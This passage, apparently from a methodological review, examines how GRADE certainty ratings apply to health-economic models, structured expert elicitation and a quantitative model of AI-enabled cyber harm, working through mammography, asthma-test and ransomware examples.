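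All the modellers assumed that a campaign's full effect would last at least a year. The few studies that followed people after a campaign found either a decline or no change from baseline. The New Zealand modellers assumed that using an app would add the equivalent of 1.6 hours of brisk walking a week, a figure from mostly small trials in which people often also received counselling or other help. In Ghent, the programme saved money in every run of the probabilistic sensitivity analysis, yet the reviewers rated the model low. The model's main analysis used a 20-year horizon and assumed, based on a one-year study, that the effect would last as long as the programme did.

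Scoring the quality of reporting conflicts with the 2021 guidance, in which Brozek and colleagues keep reporting apart from credibility. The scheme scores the two separately but counts both towards the overall level of certainty, so modellers could raise the certainty of a wrong estimate by documenting it well. A separate score for reporting also means that one missing list of inputs could lower three domains: reporting, inputs and credibility. A rater who cannot check an undisclosed assumption can instead record the doubt once, under the domain it affects. It is hard to tell how much the reporting score mattered in practice. The Australian study gave no details of its model and was still rated higher than the New Zealand one.

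Another oddity is that one of the scheme's five components is the certainty of the model's outputs, which is what the whole rating is meant to establish in GRADE. The reviewers themselves note that the scheme's use has yet to be evaluated.

### The same scheme, adapted to trials

Two members of that team also worked on a later review, *Behaviour change interventions to improve physical activity in adults* (Barrett, Begg and colleagues, 2024). It credits the earlier scheme and keeps its three scores, but changes what they describe. "Certainty of model inputs" became "certainty of trial", and "directness of model" became "applicability of trial". The review also excluded evaluations that were not based on a trial. It rated 14 of 16 economic evaluations moderate, one high and one low, which looks much more encouraging than the earlier ratings.

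The 14 moderate ratings therefore do not show that economic models have improved since the earlier review. Some evaluations in the newer review did use modelling. The only one that Barrett and colleagues rated high is also the one they describe as adding a model after the trial. Another, which they rated moderate, reports lifetime results, which cannot come from trial data alone.

The ratings closely match scores on a separate 19-item checklist of methodological quality. The evaluation rated high met all 19 items, the one rated low met 11, and the rest met between 13 and 18. This suggests that the ratings mostly reflected how well each team had conducted and reported its evaluation.

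GRADE rates how far to trust a body of evidence as a whole. Barrett and colleagues conclude with moderate certainty that the programmes they reviewed are cost-effective ways to increase activity. But only three of the eight programmes they could compare met their benchmark of at most $1 per MET-hour (the energy a person uses in an hour at rest). The results ranged from a saving of about $6 per MET-hour to a cost of $118. Five of 11 programmes were cost-effective when measured in QALYs. Each evaluation may deserve its moderate rating, but a GRADE rater would have to explain why the evaluations disagree or lower the certainty for inconsistency.

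### Rating by number of studies

Sidiropoulou and Fonseca (2025), in *A Systematic Review of the Cost-Effectiveness of Screening Modalities for Breast Cancer*, rated bodies of evidence using a modified version of GRADE that makes the number of studies an explicit criterion. A high rating requires at least eight studies, consistent results across regions, and a score of at least 20 out of 28 on CHEERS, a checklist for reporting economic evaluations. A moderate rating requires four to seven studies, and evidence from three or fewer is rated low.

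In twelve European studies, mammograms for women aged 50 to 69 cost an estimated 3,000 to 8,000 euros per QALY, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as high. They rated certainty as moderate for magnetic resonance imaging in women at high risk (four studies) and low for digital breast tomosynthesis (three studies).

A count of studies measures how often researchers have examined a question, which has some value because a result that 12 teams have found is less likely to come from one team's mistake. Egger and colleagues also say that GRADE raters consider the number of higher- and lower-quality studies. But *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists neither the number of studies nor the quality of reporting among the GRADE criteria. A shortage of studies matters in GRADE mainly when it leaves too few patients or events for a precise estimate. Canelo-Aybar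 and colleagues gave the single large British trial of yearly against three-yearly mammograms a moderate rating, although a rule based on counting studies would have made it low.

A count of studies also doesn't show whether they are independent. Of the 19 Swiss studies of back pain among the GBD's sources, nine are waves of the same household survey and four are rounds of the same survey of schoolchildren. Two more each report a prevalence of 39.8% among 1,470 young people, so they probably describe one sample. If they do, that sample accounts for four of the 67 entries on back pain, because the GBD lists both studies for Spain as well. Spain's two studies of knee osteoarthritis also have identical sample sizes and results. Switzerland would be in the top band for back pain by number of studies alone, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues rated it very low.

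Economic models can share faults in the same way. Sidiropoulou and Fonseca report that most of the studies they reviewed assumed full or optimal participation in screening, although only 35% of women in Greece take part. Many used treatment costs from before expensive targeted drugs arrived. Assumed rates of overdiagnosis ranged from 1% to 30%. The reviewers list these problems as limitations, but their criteria for quality levels omit them, and a thirteenth study with the same assumptions would have made the evidence look stronger.

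The high rating is also hard to reconcile with the input limit. According to Sidiropoulou and Fonseca, the European Commission's panel recommended organised screening at ages 50 to 69 on evidence of moderate certainty. The cost per QALY depends on the health benefit of screening, so its certainty would normally be moderate at best. The best defence of a high rating is that the estimates are well below the decision threshold. Britain's health service uses a threshold of about 23,000 euros per QALY. If costs stayed the same, the health gain would have to be about 65% smaller than estimated for even the least favourable figure, 8,000 euros, to reach it. A rater who asks only whether screening is good value at that threshold could therefore accept a lot of uncertainty about the inputs. Three sound studies would support this argument as well as 12.

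A more recent review, *Cost-Effectiveness of Virtual Emergency Care Models* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used GRADE's own domains and also rated the certainty of its cost-effectiveness evidence as high. It cites the 2021 guidance and examines services such as video consultations with a distant stroke specialist. The rating is based on ten studies with consistently positive findings. In their summary table, Shankar, Wang and colleagues lower the certainty by one level for risk of bias, then raise it by one for a large effect and one for a dose-response gradient. In their methods section, however, they say the dose-response criterion is not directly applicable to economic evaluations. They lower the evidence on patient transfers by one level, raise it by one, and rate it as moderate. If both outcomes started from the same level, the dose-response upgrade raised cost-effectiveness to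 high. The table also counts four of the ten studies as modelling studies, while the review's description of study designs counts six.

### How far the ratings can be compared

These reviews all borrow their levels of certainty from GRADE, but they attach them to different things.

| Review | What one rating covers | How the raters reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Muñoz Laguna and colleagues | One condition in one country | Started at high and took off levels |
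| Physical activity campaigns | One economic model | Combined five scores, including reporting |
| Barrett and colleagues | One trial-based evaluation | Combined five similar scores, reworded for trials |
| Sidiropoulou and Fonseca | All studies of one screening method in one group of women | Counted studies, then considered consistency and reporting |
| Shankar and colleagues | All studies of one outcome | Took off and added levels |

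Comparisons of ratings are safest within a single review, because the same people applied the same rules. The GBD ratings support the conclusion that the estimate of knee osteoarthritis is better supported in Canada than in Brazil. The high rating for virtual emergency care and the low rating for the GBD's back pain figures come from different reviews, so they do not show that the evidence for virtual emergency care is stronger. The difference between low and moderate in the two reviews of physical activity does not measure the advantage of trials over models, because the programmes differ as well as the methods.

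Certainty ratings on the same subject may apply to different comparisons. Canelo-Aybar and colleagues rated the certainty of evidence on the modelled effects of changing the interval between mammograms as very low, while Sidiropoulou and Fonseca rated the certainty of evidence on the cost-effectiveness of screening every two years as high. The second rating mainly concerns screening compared with no screening. A health ministry could therefore accept both ratings and have good grounds for offering mammograms to women aged 50 to 69, but very little certainty about what it would gain or lose by inviting them every three years instead of every two.

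## Expert judgement as a model input in health technology assessment

A cost-effectiveness model needs a value for every input, including those that nobody has measured. Such inputs are common in health technology assessment, in which public bodies decide whether a drug, test or device is worth paying for. These bodies increasingly assess products close to launch, when there is little evidence, so modellers ask experts for the missing values. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found expert judgement in 23 of 25 company submissions to England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). According to the consultancy Lumanity's *New guidance on HTA in the Netherlands*, Dutch guidelines now require expert elicitation for unknown quantities, and NICE has preferred structured methods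 since 2022.

An expert's estimate, such as "about 30%, and probably between 10% and 60%", goes into a model like any other number. A GRADE rater then has to decide how much to trust it.

### Expert evidence and expert opinion

Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, separate what experts have observed from what they conclude. For example, if a surgeon has operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer and none died of it, that observation is evidence, but the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is an opinion. The paper advises guideline panels to collect experts' observations only where research is missing or inadequate. Panels should collect them on structured forms, preferably before meeting, and appraise them as they would research.

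The main example is a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder. The guideline's developers asked experts how many patients they had seen and how large they thought the effects of various treatments were. The developers appraised the answers as if they were a case series (a report on several patients with no comparison group) and rated the certainty very low because of risk of bias and imprecision.

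A doctor filling in that form can report the number of patients from observation, but must estimate the size of an effect, because no doctor can see what would have happened without treatment. By Schünemann and colleagues' definition, that estimate is at least partly opinion. Most elicited model inputs are similar, because the expert uses experience to estimate something they have never counted.

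GRADE appears to have no rule for probabilities elicited from experts. Schünemann and colleagues do not discuss model inputs. Brozek and colleagues advise judging each input by the GRADE rules for its kind of evidence, but this leaves open what kind of evidence an elicited probability is.

Guideline developers do not agree on the terms either. *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines*, a study of 98 scientific societies, treats expert evidence as a form of expert opinion. *The Semmelweis Framework* builds on that study and divides expert opinion into clinical experience, reasoning from mechanisms, indirect evidence and evidence of very low certainty. Panels often use the label "expert opinion" without making clear which of these they used. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* reports that 91% of recommendations gave no reason for the label, and that the evidence cited most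 often came from studies of a different question.

Some grading systems assign a level of evidence to expert opinion itself. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* found 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion, and 16 of them put it on the same level as low or very low quality evidence. But the use of judgement alone cannot justify a low rating, because every guideline depends on judgement. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) argue in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* that contrasting evidence-based guidelines with consensus-based ones is misleading, since panels need consensus for both.

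### How a structured elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for turning experts' beliefs into probabilities. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, report in full the project behind their shorter paper. They reviewed 16 existing guidelines and found agreement on only a few points and little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method. Their protocol therefore rests largely on principles, such as using methods that suit doctors with little training in statistics.

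The first step is to choose the experts. Bojke and colleagues recommend at least five, selected for their knowledge of the subject and to represent a range of views. One study they cite found that groups of 3 to 16 performed best, with about six being optimal. Organisers should record conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid because the people who know a treatment best are often the most invested in its success.

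The organisers should ask experts about things they could observe. "Out of 100 patients like this, how many would heal within six months?" is better than a question about an odds ratio. If two inputs are linked, the organisers can ask about one assuming a given value for the other. They also have to distinguish uncertainty from variation between patients. A doctor asked for a range of healing times may give the times of the fastest and slowest patients, when the model needs the range in which the average could lie.

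Training covers probability, common biases and the task itself. A pilot with a few people shows whether the questions make sense. Experts should give their lowest and highest plausible values before their central one, because people who start from a single figure tend to stay too close to it (anchoring).

Experts then express their uncertainty in one of two ways. With "chips and bins", they place chips in intervals to show how likely each interval is. An expert who puts 6 of 20 chips between 30% and 40% gives that interval a probability of 30%. With bisection, experts name the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, and then divide each half in the same way. Experts answer alone, see a graph of the result and can revise their answers. After any discussion, an analyst fits a smooth distribution to each expert's answers and combines the distributions.

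An ISPOR task force has since published its own report, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

### Equal weights and performance weights

The usual way to combine the distributions is a weighted average, called a linear pool. For any range of values, the pooled probability is:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

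Here *p*₁ is the first expert's probability for that range, *w*₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the invented example below, three experts estimate the share of patients who would take up a treatment. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| | Central estimate | Equal weight | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Expert B | 20% | 0.33 | 0.4 |
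| Expert C | 60% | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Pooled mean** | | 30% | 14% |
| **Pooled standard deviation** | | 22 points | 7 points |

The experts' answers are the same in both cases, but changing the weights halves the mean and cuts the spread by two thirds. A model sensitive to uptake could support different decisions under the two sets of weights.

Performance weights usually come from Cooke's "classical model". Experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. Experts score well if their ranges contain the true values about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. One question is too few, because even a good expert's 90% range will miss one time in ten. With ten questions, the usual recommended minimum, an expert whose 90% ranges are right 90% of the time has only about a one in 600 chance of capturing five or fewer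 of the true values.

Bojke and colleagues summarise tests of this method in 78 applications, where performance weights were consistently more accurate and more informative than equal weights. However, those comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. Colson and Cooke avoided this by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest, and performance weights still did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in 1,500.

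This is good evidence that experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on similar ones, and separate data on geopolitical forecasts support the same conclusion. But the count of 26 doesn't show how large the advantage was, and one of the two researchers devised the method. Seed questions also have known answers, so success on them may not carry over to a question about a new drug that nobody has used for long.

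Bojke and colleagues still recommend equal weights for health technology assessment. Good seed questions are hard to find in health care, and a panel may mix surgeons, nurses and epidemiologists who would not be equally familiar with the same questions. The health care elicitations that had tested performance weights used four seed questions or fewer. Equal weighting also keeps every expert's view in the result, so disagreement widens the distribution. This argument is weaker if an expert is wrong, as expert C may be in the example.

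### How well calibrated experts are

Experts are well calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Both experts and novices tend to be overconfident, so their ranges are too narrow. Bojke and colleagues give the example of 80% intervals that contain the true value less than half the time.

They also ran their own experiments, with 72 participants who were mostly undergraduates. In the first, participants watched a treatment succeed or fail in simulated patients and then gave a distribution for its success rate. The researchers knew what each participant had seen, so they could calculate the distribution that the data justified.

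Participants' central estimates were about right on average, but they misjudged their uncertainty. When the data supported a precise estimate, the standard deviations of their distributions were typically almost four times as large as they should have been. When the data supported only a rough estimate, the standard deviations were about half the right size. Participants were therefore underconfident when they had good information and overconfident when they had poor information, which is when elicitation is mostly used.

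In a further experiment, participants saw a summary of what a group supposedly believed and could then change their answers. When the group agreed with them, 20% did so, compared with 61% when it disagreed and was more certain than they were. Those who changed their answers had initially been about as accurate as those who didn't. Group feedback can therefore bring experts' answers closer together without relying on the most accurate experts, so a rater should not treat such agreement as independent confirmation.

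Doctors drawing on years of practice may do better or worse than students playing an abstract game. The advantage of the experiments is that the correct distribution is known, whereas nobody can say exactly what distribution a doctor's experience justifies.

### A model of asthma tests

Bojke and colleagues tested their protocol on an assessment of three handheld monitors that measure nitric oxide in the breath to help diagnose asthma. Researchers in Sheffield had built a decision tree to find out whether the monitors were good value. If a test misses a patient's asthma, it goes untreated and the patient may end up in hospital. Patients wrongly diagnosed with asthma take drugs that do not help them, and may have another serious illness that goes undiagnosed. The model assumed that doctors eventually correct both errors, and its results were particularly sensitive to how long this takes.

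No data existed on how long it takes to correct a missed or false diagnosis, so the Sheffield team asked six experts for an average and a 95% confidence interval. Only one gave figures, estimating 4 to 12 months for a missed diagnosis and apparently 12 months or more for a false one. Another expert called this estimate "not unreasonable" but described the quantities as "unknowable".

An example with invented figures shows how such an answer can determine a decision. Suppose a better test avoids 10 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, a patient with untreated asthma loses 0.05 QALYs a year, and the test costs an extra £7,000 per 1,000 patients.

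QALYs gained = 10 × 0.05 × years until correction

The test gains 0.17 QALYs at a cost of £42,000 per QALY if doctors correct the error after 4 months, and 0.5 QALYs at £14,000 per QALY if they take 12 months. Both delays are within the range the one expert gave, but a payer with a limit of £20,000 per QALY would reject the test in the first case and buy it in the second.

Bojke and colleagues instead asked what share of misdiagnosed patients would come back within a given time, which doctors could answer from experience. They put this question to four general practitioners (GPs), one fewer than the minimum that the researchers recommend, for patients with mild, moderate and severe symptoms. The table shows the ranges for adults with severe symptoms.

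| | Wrongly told they have asthma: back within 12 months | Asthma missed: back within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| GP 1 | 30–70% | 60–99% |
| GP 2 | 5–25% | 70–90% |
| GP 3 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GP 4 | 75–100% | 75–100% |

All four GPs thought most patients with missed asthma would return within six months. They disagreed so much about false diagnoses that the average of their midpoints, 62%, falls within only one GP's range.

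The exercise also had problems that a pooled figure would have hidden. GP 1 gave ranges but did not place the chips that would have turned them into distributions. GP 3 was not sure that the answers reflected their own views. For adults with moderate symptoms and missed asthma, GP 3 put the share who return at 60–90% within 6 months but 45–80% within 12. If both ranges are cumulative, they are inconsistent, because the share who have returned cannot fall over time.

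Designing and running the exercise took seven months. Bojke and colleagues did not combine the answers or put them into the cost model, because they wanted to test the protocol rather than repeat the assessment. The case shows that the result depended on an elicited input, but it does not show whether a better elicitation would have changed the verdict on the monitors.

### Three positions on rating an elicited input

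On one view, an elicited number is a body of evidence, and raters should judge it by how the team obtained it. Schünemann and colleagues give research priority over expert judgement because systematic methods reduce bias and open reporting lets others check the work. Elicitations can also be systematic and openly reported, to varying degrees. The usual GRADE domains also fit fairly well. Conflicts of interest and overconfidence raise the risk of bias, experience with a different kind of patient is indirect evidence, and the GPs' unexplained disagreement about false diagnoses is inconsistency.

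The tests of performance weighting partly support this position. They show that some experts are reliably better than others and that seed questions can identify them, but not that following a protocol makes panels more accurate. A rater who raised an input's certainty because the team had trained its experts and run a pilot would be relying on steps with little evidence behind them. The checklists for model credibility have the same weakness. Experts' results on seed questions close to the target question would be a better basis for the rating, and a rater could require the same results from experts simulated by language models.

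A stricter view is that the certainty of an elicited input should never be rated above very low. The antiphospholipid guideline, the best precedent for this view, rated experts' reports of their own patients very low, and an elicited probability is further from observation than a count of patients. Elicitation adds no new data, and five experts who have read the same small trial do not provide five independent pieces of evidence. A ceiling would also stop modellers from claiming a higher rating by replacing a poor study with a panel of experts. Under the input limit, any output sensitive to an elicited input would then also be rated very low.

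The precedent supports a fixed ceiling less than it appears to, because the developers based their rating on risk of bias and imprecision in that case, not on a general rule about experts. A fixed ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that some experts' accuracy is predictable. All four GPs agreed that most adults with severe symptoms and missed asthma return within six months, but a fixed ceiling would give that claim the same rating as any estimate for false diagnoses, where the GPs disagreed. Very low is still a sensible starting point for an untested panel, and nearly all panels in health care are untested, given how few seed questions past elicitations used.

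Others may object that a rating adds nothing, because the distribution already represents the uncertainty. A probabilistic sensitivity analysis carries that uncertainty through to the output, and decision makers can use the result to calculate the value of further research. A four-level label is cruder and could lead raters to count imprecision twice.

This argument depends on the distribution having the right width, and people in the experiments got the width wrong. Suppose a panel gives an 80% interval for an input, and the lower end is the decision threshold. The panel is saying there is a 10% chance that the input falls below the threshold. If intervals like this one contain the truth only half the time, and miss equally often on each side, the real chance is 25%. An analyst could not detect this difference from the distribution alone. They could widen the distribution to correct for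 overconfidence, but would need the panel's results on seed questions to know by how much.

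## A model of cyber harm from AI misuse

Health economists ask experts to estimate the model inputs that nobody has measured, and in a model of the damage criminals could do with artificial intelligence, most inputs have to be estimated this way. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, published one of the first such models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

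Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate systemic risks, which include cyber offence. Most companies' safety policies instead set thresholds for what an AI can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that these thresholds generally lack probabilities and often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A regulator could compare an estimate of harm in dollars a year with a fixed limit, much as the US aviation authority requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

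### From benchmark scores to dollars

The model multiplies four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues first sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. They kept nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state agency that steals weapon designs. They used police and industry reports and a review by one cybersecurity expert to estimate the four factors for each scenario, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They divided the chance of success into steps, all of which an attacker must complete.

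They then linked the factors to *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks for AI. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Estimators had to say, for example, how many attackers there would be if an AI could solve a particular task and every easier one. When a developer releases a new AI, users of the risk model can look up the AI's score instead of asking the experts again.

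Finally, Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a simulation. In each run, they picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. This is a probabilistic sensitivity analysis that gives all experts equal weight.

They ran the model for three cases: no AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical "saturated" AI that can solve even the hardest of the chosen benchmark tasks. In both AI cases, every attacker can use the AI without restriction, as if the developer had no working safeguards.

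In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope that such models will let people say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year once an AI passes a given score. Like the probabilities from any probabilistic sensitivity analysis, that 90% would not be a GRADE level of certainty.

### Ransomware without AI

In one scenario, gangs of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The table shows the estimates without AI.

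| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

The chance that an attack succeeds is 6.4%, the product of the chances of success at each step. The expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

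Little evidence supports some of these inputs. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 groups carry out ransomware attacks and that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They also assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs. Less favourable assumptions at each stage give 1, and more favourable ones give 40.

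They checked the result against the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in ransoms in 2024. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, the total would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close. But the check leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage per attack. It also uses the same assumed figure of 700 groups, and it tests only the estimates without AI.

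### What AI adds in the model

The AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, so a high count is unsurprising. Expected harm was even higher with the saturated AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

The next table shows how some inputs to the ransomware scenario changed. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets where Murray and colleagues report them. The figures with AI come from experts simulated by a language model.

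| Input | No AI | AI of October 2025 | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15% to 50%) | 34% (12% to 63%) | 30% (12% to 62%) |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.30m to $1.50m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

The changes are small compared with the ranges, but gains at several steps multiply. Multiplying the most likely values for every step gives a success rate of about 11% with the AI of October 2025 and 14% with the saturated AI, up from 6.4%. These rates are rough because the product of the most likely values is not the average result.

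Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to a similar degree to the uncertainty about total harm. They measured each factor's contribution by how much the distribution of total harm changes once that factor's value is known. The main factor behind the increase in harm differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Part of the reduction has a less interesting cause. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the fitted distribution is:

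average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline runs from 0 to 80 attackers, with a most likely value of 10. The average is (0 + 40 + 80) ÷ 6 = 20. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average drops to 10, so expected harm halves.

### How simulated experts compared with people

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For each of 50 combinations of factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. After an online discussion led by people with a record of accurate forecasting, the experts made all their estimates again.

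Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts also produced estimates for the ransomware scenario, which could be compared with those of the nine people.

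The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing a step were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts gave much lower figures for some other quantities, by up to 70%, so the human experts predicted far larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. These gaps grow quickly because the model multiplies the quantities together. If one group's figures for attackers, attacks per attacker and damage are each half of the other's, its estimate of total harm is only an eighth as large.

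The instructions to the language model may have contributed to the low figures. The network defender's profile included a tendency to estimate attackers' abilities conservatively, and another profile described a risk-averse compliance officer. The comparison for October 2025 is also inexact, because the two groups' results for that level are based on different benchmark tasks. But the tasks for the saturated AI were the same, and the gap was still large.

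The human panel's distributions had longer tails for more capable AIs, which makes sense because nobody has seen what criminals would do with such AIs. The simulated experts showed no such pattern in their uncertainty. They sometimes predicted that an AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, although by definition it could solve the easier ones too. The human panel's estimates of total harm rose steadily with task difficulty, but seeing all the tasks together may have encouraged people to give rising figures.

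None of this shows which group was closer to the truth because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in real attacks. The human answers also had faults. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task. Experts who disagreed with the rest of a panel did not consistently give the wider ranges one might expect, since the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

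A rater should not count the five simulated experts as five independent opinions. They all come from one language model, so, like the breast screening models, they probably share errors. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve their answers, so Murray and colleagues used only one round.

### When attack steps rise and fall together

Multiplying the chances of success at each step can also give the wrong answer if the steps are related. In an invented attack with five steps, the chance of success at each step is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so the average is 0.5.

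If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing all five is:

0.5⁵ = 3.1%

If they rise and fall together, so that all five chances are 0.2 or all five are 0.8, it is:

(0.2⁵ + 0.8⁵) ÷ 2 = 16.4%

This could happen if half of all companies had good security at every step and the other half had poor security at every step. The average for each step is the same in both calculations, but the attack succeeds more than five times as often in the second, and almost all of those successes are at poorly defended companies.

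Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of completing each step if the attacker has completed the previous one, so they do not simply assume that the steps are independent. In the example, 80% of the companies where the first step succeeds are poorly defended, so the chance of success at the second step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The expert's estimate depends on whether they take that share of poorly defended companies into account.

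| Earlier successes the expert considers | Chances for the five steps | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 each time | 3.1% |
| Only the previous step | 0.5, then 0.68 each time | 10.7% |
| All earlier steps | 0.5, 0.68, 0.76, 0.79, 0.80 | 16.4% |

Murray and colleagues argue that asking about the previous step is enough, because an attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if an attacker who has completed the previous step must have completed all the earlier ones, and if the expert takes that into account. An expert who considers only the previous step would underestimate the chance of success by about a third.

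The same mistake is easy to make with the evidence for the baseline. Some of it describes businesses in general, such as a report that 58% of backups fail when companies try to use them. The model needs the failure rate for companies whose other defences have already failed, so the researchers had to use their judgement to adjust for the difference.

Uncertainty about how useful AI will be can also link the steps, because an expert who underestimates its help at one step may underestimate it at every step. The model draws all the values in a run from the same expert, which preserves differences between optimists and pessimists. But its structure implies that, once the benchmark score is fixed, it draws that expert's values for different steps independently, so it could understate both the average success rate and the chance of a very bad outcome.

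### An illustrative GRADE rating

Nobody appears to have published a GRADE rating of this model. The rating below is original and illustrates one way to apply the 2021 guidance by Brozek and colleagues.

Suppose a regulator would require stronger safeguards if the AI available in October 2025 at least doubled the annual harm from ransomware attacks on small businesses. The output to rate is the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, based on the nine human experts' estimates.

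The ideal target model would cover small businesses in the regulator's country over one year. It would compare attackers who have the AI access criminals really have with attackers who have none, and it would count all economic losses. It would include several ways of breaking in, the links between steps, and the measures companies take in response, including their own use of AI.

Rating a ratio instead of a dollar figure changes how much some inputs matter. If the true number of gangs is four times the estimate both with and without AI, the figure of $102 million is far too low, but the ratio stays the same. The poor evidence on the number of gangs is therefore less of a problem for the ratio, while the estimates of what AI adds matter for both outputs. The researchers likewise advise that their results are better suited to comparisons than to absolute figures.

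The table gives one rater's judgement in each domain, and a reasonable alternative.

| Domain | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of inputs | Very low, because an untested panel estimated what AI adds | Low, because the elicitation was structured and openly reported |
| Credibility of the model | Serious concerns: no test against real attacks with AI, and no response from defenders | Minor concerns, because defenders may change little within a year |
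| Indirectness | Serious: puzzles stand in for criminal skills, and attackers have unrestricted access to AI | Minor, because determined criminals can often get round safeguards |
| Inconsistency | Serious: human and simulated experts disagree about the size of the increase | None, because simulated experts are not a separate body of evidence |
| Imprecision | Serious: a few extreme results pull the average above the middle half of simulated values | No further reduction, because the wide ranges already lowered the rating of the inputs |
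| Publication bias | Little concern, because the team built its own model | Some concern about inputs, because victims conceal attacks and security firms may exaggerate threats |

The first rater reaches very low certainty from the inputs alone. The input limit applies because all four factors influence the result and experts had to estimate the effect of AI on each. Concerns in the other domains cannot lower the rating further. The second rater could reach low certainty, but would need a much better record of the panel's accuracy to justify moderate certainty.

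Neither rater has grounds to raise the certainty level. The estimated harm increases with the AI's ability, which resembles a dose-response gradient, but the experts were answering questions about tasks arranged by difficulty. The model is also not clearly conservative, because leaving out defenders' responses probably makes the estimate too high and using old benchmark results probably makes it too low.

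Indirectness is harder to judge if the decision is whether a company should release one more AI. Criminals already have access to other AIs, so the company might want to know how much risk the new one would add. A comparison with a world without AI would then be seriously indirect. Jackson and colleagues see a danger in comparing a new AI only with existing ones, because each may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing.

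A lower threshold would make a higher rating easier to defend. If the regulator asks only whether AI increases harm at all, the human and simulated experts agree that it does in this scenario. Jackson and colleagues also describe a real case, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort money from them. The case supports the claim that AI can help an attacker, but it has no comparison group and does not support the claim that AI doubles harm.

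### Inputs that go out of date

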